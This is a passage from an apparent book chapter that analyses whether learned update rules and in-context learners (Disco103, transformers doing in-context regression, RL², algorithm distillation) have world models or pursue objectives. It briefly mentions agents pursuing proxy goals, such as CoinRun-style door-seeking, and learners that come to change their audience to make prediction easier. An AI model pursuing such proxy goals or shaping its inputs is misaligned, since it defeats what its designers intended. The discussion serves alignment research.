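The slower recurrent network is a better place to look for something the rule itself represents, because its memory belongs to the rule and builds up during a training run. Luo tested it by interfering with this memory while the agent kept learning. On Catch, a simple game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball, he multiplied all rewards by a constant. With its memory working normally, Disco103 trained good agents with rewards from a thousandth to a thousand times their usual size. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, Disco103 succeeded only with rewards of the usual size or larger.

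Luo then gave new runs, with rewards a thousandth of the usual size, a memory from an earlier run. When he held the memory fixed, the agents scored 0.93 (1 is perfect play) if it came from a run with equally small rewards, but 0.02 if it came from a run with rewards a thousand times the usual size. The score rose to 0.53 when the rule could update the mismatched memory.

This memory plausibly represents how large rewards are in the current run, in which case the transplanted memory misrepresented their size. It may also hold other things that differ between such runs, but it seems to concern the conditions of training more than the game. When Luo reversed the agent's observations partway through training, agents recovered completely even if the rule's memory had stopped changing, because the relearning happened in the agent's own parameters.

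### Does either represent the meta-objective?

The agent comes closest to representing the meta-objective, because $q$ estimates the reward the agent will collect in its own game. So $q$ represents something very like $G$, but only for one game and the agent's current policy. The meta-objective averages over many games and scores agents at the end of their training, and nothing in the agent corresponds to that average or to the end-of-training score. People also defined $q$ by hand, so we can't credit the outer loop with discovering it.

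The case that Disco103 pursues the objective it was selected for is stronger than it was for Lion, which receives no information about the held-out accuracy it was selected for. Disco103 receives rewards, which its meta-objective adds up. It also has the history of learning over whole episodes that Butlin requires for a goal. In new games, it usually makes agents better at getting reward, whatever earns reward there. When Luo reversed the sign of the rewards during training, agents trained with Disco103 ended with nearly perfect scores under the new rewards.

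However, A2C did just as well after that reversal. It also takes rewards as input and uses forecasts of future reward to judge earlier actions. If this is enough for a rule to pursue reward, then A2C, which was designed by hand, pursues it too, as the deflationary view predicts.

The rule can receive rewards without representing the meta-objective. A reward of 1 at step 12 indicates only that something good happened in this game. To estimate how the trained agent will score, the rule would have to combine many such rewards with a forecast of further learning, and Luo's experiments give no sign that its memory holds such an estimate. The rule also doesn't choose between updates. It raises the targets for some moves and lowers them for others, but it produces one set of targets in a single pass and never compares that set with an alternative.

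So the agent, more than the rule, seems to pursue reward in the game, and the rule is a good method for making it do so. This distinction is much harder to draw for recurrent and transformer agents that learn within their activations, with no outside rule changing their parameters.

### Interfering with the predictions

Removing $y$ and $z$ would be the simplest experiment, but the result would be hard to interpret. Luo and Li report that the invented predictions keep an agent's policy from collapsing onto too few actions, even when the predictions are spread almost evenly over their 600 categories and so contain very little information. (They give the entropy as 8.485 nats, which needs explaining because a single distribution over 600 categories can't exceed about 6.40.) If they are right, an agent could do worse without the predictions because its policy collapsed, which would have nothing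 to do with forecasting.

A more precise test would change only what the predictions indicate. Researchers could take a recorded stretch of play that ends just before a large reward, replace the final $y$ and $z$ with values from a situation where no reward is near, and run the frozen rule again with the same $q$, actions and rewards. If the targets for the earlier moves fall, the rule was using the forecast. If they stay the same, the predictions probably help in some other way, such as by improving the layers they share with the policy. To check this, researchers could let the agent learn its predictions as usual but give the rule a constant in their place.

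Even a clear drop in the targets would show only that the rule responds to forecasts of reward. To test whether it pursues high final reward, we could corrupt the predictions passed from the agent to the rule so that they keep indicating rewards that never arrive. A rule that pursued high final reward should come to rely on these predictions less, which Disco103's slow memory might allow, while a rule with a fixed response to them would keep raising the wrong targets. The corruption would have to start late in a training run, because every new agent begins with meaningless predictions and the outer loop has already had many chances to make the rule discount those.

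## In-context learning: a learned learner with a model of the world

In DiscoRL, an agent makes forecasts and a separate rule uses them to change the agent's parameters. A transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, can learn without a separate rule or any change to its parameters. If its input contains a few English words with their French translations, followed by another English word, it will usually translate that word. It can often do the same with a newly invented code.

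This ability is called in-context learning. In the terms used for update rules, the outer loop is the network's pretraining, usually on huge amounts of text. The meta-objective is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the network predicts what comes next. The inner loop happens inside the network while it processes the prompt.

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words or numbers) and keeps a vector for each. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from every vector. To update a token's vector, it compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and adds in their values, giving more weight to those with better matching keys. A small network then processes each vector separately. The parameters fix how the layer computes queries, keys and values, but the weight of each value depends on the prompt, so examples in the prompt can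 change how the transformer processes the token that follows them.

### One attention layer, one gradient step

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues worked out parameters with which a single attention layer does the same thing as one step of gradient descent. Suppose a prompt contains $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct output $y_i$, followed by a new input $x$. One way to predict the missing output is to fit a line $y=Wx$ to the examples by lowering the loss

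$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)^2$$

If $W$ starts at 0, a step of size $\eta$ takes it to $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_ix_i$, and the prediction for $x$ becomes

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\,x)$$

Attention can compute this sum directly. The key of each example is $x_i$, its value is $y_i$, and the query is $x$, so the product $x_ix$ measures how well the key and query match. This construction has to leave out softmax, which normally turns the matches into positive shares that add up to 1. Attention without softmax is called linear attention.

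Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and the step size is 0.3. At $W=0$ the loss is 5 and the gradient is −5, so one step of gradient descent moves $W$ to 1.5 and predicts 4.5. The attention layer gets matches of 3 and 6, weights the values 2 and 4 by them to get 30, and multiplies by 0.3/2, which also gives 4.5. The rule behind the examples, $y=2x$, would give 6.

The layer also subtracts its new predictions from the examples' targets, which leaves 0.5 and 1. A second layer does the same with these remainders and adds 1.125 to the prediction. The total is 5.625, the same as after a second step of gradient descent, although neither layer computes $W$ or the loss.

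### What training produces

The construction shows only that suitable parameters exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples. Its loss matched that of one gradient step with the best step size, and its parameters nearly matched the constructed ones after a correction for scale. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains why, proving that a single linear attention layer reaches its lowest possible pretraining loss on such problems by taking one gradient step.

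The trained layer's loss also rose steeply when the researchers gave it larger inputs than it was trained on, just as gradient descent's did with the same step size. In this respect the layer is another learned step size, tuned for a certain range of curvatures and unable to adjust to others.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, and a variant that also transforms the inputs to correct for curvature described them well. The resemblance was weaker with softmax and the other standard parts of a transformer. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, independently found a more elaborate construction. In their experiments, only small models behaved like gradient descent, while bigger ones behaved more like ordinary least squares, which computes the best-fitting line directly.

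These networks had trained on regression problems laid out as such. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, used a setting closer to language modelling, where transformers only had to predict the next item $s_{t+1}$ in sequences from simple dynamical systems. They proposed that the networks build a small linear model $\Phi$ of each sequence as they go, by lowering

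$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\,\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

This would require an early layer to join each item to the one before it, so that later layers could treat the two as an input and its correct output. In the experiments, which all used artificial sequences, the researchers could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the trained first layer's output. The same mechanism also let the networks learn new tasks from examples.

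They call the learned process a mesa-optimizer, mainly to stress that it came from training rather than from the network's design. This usage is looser than the definition that requires search guided by a represented objective. The construction computes one weighted sum per layer and never compares two values of $\Phi$.

### The objection from language models

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) accept that some transformers can do gradient descent in this way, but doubt that language models trained on ordinary text do.

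One of their arguments is that, in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction would make more than 99.99 per cent of the key and query parameters zero, while LLaMA's real parameters are nowhere near that sparse. I don't think this settles much on its own, because rotating the vectors would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes.

Their evidence about behaviour is stronger. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models often answer differently when someone reorders the examples in a prompt. The researchers put eight examples from AGNews, a set of news stories labelled by topic, into ten orders. LLaMA's outputs varied much more across these orders than those of copies fine-tuned on the same examples, even when the fine-tuning methods processed examples one at a time.

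The ten most likely next tokens differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. On AGNews, fine-tuning reached 42 per cent accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69 per cent. Prompting usually did better with few examples, perhaps because the model recognises a task it has already learned.

This is good evidence that prompting a language model isn't equivalent to fine-tuning it. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the language model runs gradient descent on a small model hidden in its activations. Shen and colleagues couldn't test every set of parameters that might make up that small model, so they tried the value parameters of single layers. *IA2* (2025) also found little similarity between the activations of fine-tuned models and those of prompted ones. Fine-tuning worked better when the model was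 first trained to reproduce the prompted activations.

A result from Google seems to point the other way. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that adding context to a transformer block has the same effect as leaving the context out and changing the parameters of its small network. If attention outputs the vector $a$ without the context and $a'$ with it, and $M$ is the small network's first matrix, then

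$$M a' = \left(M+\frac{M(a'-a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\right)a$$

But this equation holds for any $M$, including a random one, and the change depends on the new input as well as the examples. We can therefore always redescribe the effect of context as a parameter update, but the equation doesn't show that the update lowers a loss. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to more realistic transformers and leaves studying the updates in models trained on language to later work.

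### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The main alternative starts from the text that models train on. A document usually stays on one subject and in one style, so predicting it well involves working out what kind of document it is. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that a model treats the examples in a prompt the same way, by inferring a concept $z$ that they share:

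$$p(y\mid \text{prompt})=\sum_z p(y\mid z,\text{prompt})\;p(z\mid\text{prompt})$$

Suppose half of all sequences come from a fair die and half from a loaded die that lands on six half the time. After two sixes, the probability that the die is loaded is 0.9, because the loaded die produces two sixes a quarter of the time and the fair die only one time in 36. The best estimate of the probability of another six is therefore $0.9\times\frac12+0.1\times\frac16$, or about 0.47. Xie and colleagues found in-context learning in both transformers and recurrent networks trained on a small artificial language. The order of the examples affected the results, as it does in real language models but not in batch gradient descent.

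Transformers can come very close to ideal Bayesian predictions. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) found that they nearly matched the ideal on synthetic tasks after three or four examples. Large language models are less consistent. A Bayesian predictor that gives a coin's next toss a 60 per cent chance of heads must also expect its later forecasts to average 60 per cent. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested this condition by letting models continue their own sequences. Their forecasts met it over short stretches but drifted over longer ones.

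The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because the Bayesian one describes which prediction the network makes, and gradient descent is one way to compute that prediction. In the example with (1, 2) and (2, 4), suppose slopes are normally distributed around 0 with variance 1 and the outputs have noise with variance 0.25. The Bayesian estimate of the slope is then $10/(5+0.25)$, or about 1.90. Ridge regression, which fits a line with a penalty on large slopes, gives the same estimate, and so does gradient descent on the penalised loss.

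*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a proposal along these lines, in which small transformers approximate Bayesian inference by gradient descent and larger ones do it better because they have room for more steps. In September 2026, *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* favored the Bayesian reading and described the gradient-descent reading as complementary. The January 2026 survey *Beyond the Black Box* lists the mechanism as an open question, which seems right for large language models.

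### Few training tasks or many

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that bears most directly on what a trained transformer's learning is for. The researchers pretrained transformers on regression problems that used only a fixed number of tasks, each a list of eight slopes, with new data every time. They then tested the transformers on new tasks.

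A model gets the lowest possible pretraining loss by memorizing the training tasks and inferring which one the prompt comes from. Suppose the only training tasks are slopes of 1 and −1. Given (1, 2) and (2, 4), a predictor that has memorized these tasks puts almost all its weight on a slope of 1, which fits far better than −1, and predicts 3 for the input 3. Ridge regression predicts 5.71, and the right answer is 6. More examples with a slope of 2 would only increase the memorizing predictor's weight on a slope of 1.

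With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With many more tasks, they behaved like ridge regression and handled new tasks almost as well as possible. Training on more data from the same tasks made a network more like the memorizer when there were few tasks and more like ridge regression when there were many, with the change occurring between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks.

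The networks that acted like ridge regression had a higher pretraining loss than they could have had, but they did nearly as well as possible on tasks that pretraining never included. Anyone who says that a network pursues the objective of its outer loop, which here was to lower pretraining loss, has to count this as a failure. It would be more natural to say that the frozen network pursues a good fit to the examples in its context, whatever task they come from.

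However, this may just reflect how hard memorizing is. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorizing 32,768 tasks means storing over 260,000 slopes, while ridge regression is the same short procedure for any number of tasks. Their formula, with three fitted constants, predicted the outputs of transformers almost perfectly throughout training on three kinds of problem. It also explains why a network trained on a middling number of tasks first generalizes and then, with more training, switches to memorizing.

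*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports the same reversal in networks that predict random sequences. It also reports signs of a second threshold above which the reversal never happens, apparently because the network can no longer store the tasks. Between the two thresholds, the outer loop keeps pushing towards a lower pretraining loss, and stopping it early yields a network that is good at something else. A single network can also learn in both ways. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) describes small transformers that retrieve a memorized task when the prompt fits one and otherwise learn from the statistics of the prompt.

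### The pretraining loss, the inner loss and the goal in the prompt

Regression prompts contain only examples, but a prompt for a language model can also include a goal stated in words, which may conflict with the examples. Suppose a prompt contains the false sums 2+2=5 and 3+3=7, followed by a request for the correct answer to 4+4. A learner that only fitted the examples would answer 9, while the stated goal requires 8. The pretraining loss favours whichever answer was more likely to follow such text in the training data, which could be 8 or 9.

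Unlike VeLO's user, who supplies the loss, a transformer's user supplies only examples. If the transformer fits them by minimizing squared error, its own parameters determine that loss. This makes the transformer a better candidate than the earlier cases for having an objective of its own.

But the layer computes a weighted sum, and the squared error is still part of our description of it. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that their construction is closely related to kernel smoothing, which predicts by averaging known outputs according to how similar their inputs are. We could describe the same layer that way without mentioning gradient descent or a loss.

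A goal stated in the prompt is more like the loss a user gives an update rule. The same frozen model can help one user sell a house for the highest possible price and another buy it for the lowest. If anything here pursues a high price, it is the model together with the seller's prompt.

### Do transformers have world models?

Working out a slope takes very little knowledge of the world, but other sequences are much easier to continue with a model of whatever produced them. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the board. Small probe networks could use the transformer's activations to determine what was on almost every square.

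A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the activations to represent a board on which one disc had changed colour. The transformer's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when that board couldn't arise in a real game. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the representation was simpler than it had seemed, because the network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move rather than whether it is black or white.

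Gibson and colleagues traced how a network's model of the source of a sequence affects its predictions. The networks saw sequences in which each state's probability depended only on the previous state, according to one of a fixed number of tables. The researchers replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. In the memorizing networks, this revealed a circuit that combines evidence from the whole sequence into a representation of which table is in use, and later layers depend on that representation. The generalizing networks mostly looked up what had followed the current state earlier in the prompt. The memorizing networks couldn't handle a new table, even though they had the more obvious model of their world.

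Yan and colleagues give a particularly clear picture of such a representation. In their networks, the activation vector after $t$ tokens is roughly

$$h_t\approx\mu_t+\sum_k\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k+\nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is an average, $\nu_{s_t}$ stands for the current token, and each $\theta_k$ is a direction for one training task. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ add up to 1 and come close to the Bayesian probabilities of the tasks. With the two dice, the vector after two sixes would be nine tenths of the way towards the loaded die. They found similar patterns in 12 pretrained language models, though the evidence there is less exact. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats examples in a prompt and direct changes to a language model's activations in the same terms, as two ways of changing its belief about which concept applies.

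These world models are often patchy, and can be good enough for a transformer's training but wrong about much else. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan and reported in 2024 that the networks gave good directions but implied a street map with impossible streets, and did badly when they had to make detours. In 2025 they trained a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets well, but when they trained it further to predict forces, it didn't arrive at Newton's law of gravitation.

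### Why a world model isn't enough

A network can have a world model without pursuing an objective. The Othello network tracks the board and uses that information to predict moves. The version with the clearest board representation was trained on random legal moves. It has something like beliefs about the game, but it has no preference about who wins and gives a disastrous move about the same probability as a brilliant one.

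Decision theory separates these two ingredients. An agent with beliefs $P$ and a ranking of outcomes $U$ chooses the action

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,U(s)$$

If we replace $U$ with $-U$, the agent's beliefs $P$ stay the same, but it tries to lose. A world model supplies only $P$. To pursue an objective, a system must also rank outcomes, and the ranking must affect what it does. A network could contain an accurate estimate of who is winning and still not use it to choose moves.

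Adam Karvonen (2024) trained a transformer on the text of human chess games and found that it represented both the board and the skill of the players. When games began with random moves, the network played poorly, as if it were predicting the moves of weak players. Adding a vector for high skill to its activations more than doubled its win rate. The network could already play better, but its training rewarded it for predicting players' moves, including weak ones.

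A predictor does rank its possible outputs, but only by how likely they are, and a likely outcome can be a terrible one. If the network pursued accurate prediction, we would expect it to write text that made later text easier to predict, as the learners in the news simulation came to change their audience. Ordinary pretraining does not reward this, since the next token in the training text is the same whatever the network predicts. Butlin's account also implies that the network does not pursue accurate prediction, because its outputs in this kind of training never affect later inputs.

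### Learning from reward in context

In 2016, Yan Duan, John Schulman and colleagues described RL², a form of in-context reinforcement learning. A slow reinforcement learning algorithm trains a recurrent network, which then learns quickly on its own. The network plays several episodes of one unfamiliar task. At every step it receives its current observation and its last action and reward. It keeps its hidden state between episodes, and the state resets when the task changes. The slow algorithm optimizes total reward over all the episodes of a task, so the network can gain by using an early episode to explore.

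Suppose a task consists of ten pulls, each on one of two levers. One lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 on every pull in 40 per cent of tasks and nothing in the rest. If the network tries the uncertain lever first, that pull yields 0.4 on average, less than the safe lever. But the network can then stay with the uncertain lever if it gave a reward and switch to the safe one if it didn't. This yields an average total of 6.7, compared with 5 from always pulling the safe lever. A successful outer loop will therefore produce a network that tries the uncertain lever first.

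This looks like VeLO's trade of early losses for later gains, but here the network gets feedback during the task on whether the trade has worked and changes its behavior if it hasn't. Within its training range, the frozen network passes Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, because it changes which of two levers it pulls when we swap their rewards, without retraining.

On the other hand, "try the uncertain lever, then stay if it gives a reward" is a very short rule that needs neither beliefs nor a ranking of outcomes. A policy's actions depend on past rewards just as a game-playing network's actions depend on where the ball is, and neither dependence shows that the policy searches. The case that a policy does more than follow a short rule gets stronger as tasks become more varied. A DeepMind team reported in 2023 that its Adaptive Agent, a transformer trained by reinforcement learning on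 a vast range of simulated three-dimensional tasks, could work out unfamiliar tasks within a few attempts. A short list of reactions would solve few of these.

There is also some direct evidence that language models represent reward. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) put simple reinforcement learning problems in the prompt of Llama 3 70B, a model trained only to predict text. They found activations that closely matched the difference between expected and actual reward, and interfering with these activations changed the model's estimates of the value of actions.

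### Reward by imitation

Algorithm distillation produces similar behaviour with a different training method. Michael Laskin and colleagues (2022) recorded how an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm gradually improved on many tasks, then trained a transformer to predict the next action from the history so far. On a new task, with its weights frozen, the transformer collected more reward from one episode to the next. Its inputs included rewards, but its training never scored it on how much reward it got.

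The pretraining loss is lowest if the transformer makes a beginner's mistakes at first and then improves at the pace of the recorded algorithm. If the recordings skip every second episode, the transformer should improve about twice as fast, because the recorded improvement is about twice as fast. A system that pursued reward would stop making the mistakes as soon as it could. Until someone shows a distilled transformer doing that, it is better described as imitating a learner, including the way the learner comes to get more reward.

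The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (Jonathan Lee and colleagues, 2023) falls between the two. It was trained to predict the best action for each situation instead of the learner's next action. It then explored new tasks much like a method that draws one possible task from its current beliefs and acts as if that task were real. Butlin would deny that it has a goal because the correct actions came from outside the system. Yet it combines uncertain beliefs with a preference for rewarding actions more clearly than VeLO does. This is another reason to judge a frozen system by how it works as well as how it was trained.

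### Reward in the episode or the meta-objective?

For a network trained as in RL², pursuing reward in the current task is nearly the same as pursuing the meta-objective. The meta-objective is the total reward per task, averaged over many tasks, so the network raises it by getting a high total in each.

Changing how common each kind of task is doesn't separate them cleanly. Suppose the uncertain lever now pays in only one task in twenty. Trying it lowers the average total from 5 to about 4.8, but the frozen network will keep trying it, because it starts every task with no memory of the others. The outer loop would soon correct this. So the frozen network doesn't keep the average high when the tasks change, but neither would an agent that wanted reward and had out-of-date beliefs about levers.

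A better test would link the tasks. Suppose an action lowers the reward by 1 in the current task and raises it by 2 in the next. A system that pursued a high average over tasks would take the action, at least once it knew about the link. RL² scores each task separately, so its training discourages the action, and the trained network will most likely not take it. That result would be good evidence that the network pursues reward in the current task and not the average its designers specified. An outer loop that copied successful networks might favour the action, as population-based training did in the prisoner's dilemma.

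It might still pursue neither. Like the CoinRun agent, it could have learned to seek something that always came with reward in training, such as doors of a certain colour. But the reward is one of its inputs, so researchers can check. They could set it a task in which those doors give no reward and some other object does. If it tries a few doors and then switches to the other object, and does the same with many kinds of object that were absent from training, then reward in the current task guides it. A network that passed this test would be the strongest candidate for pursuing an objective among the frozen systems considered so far.
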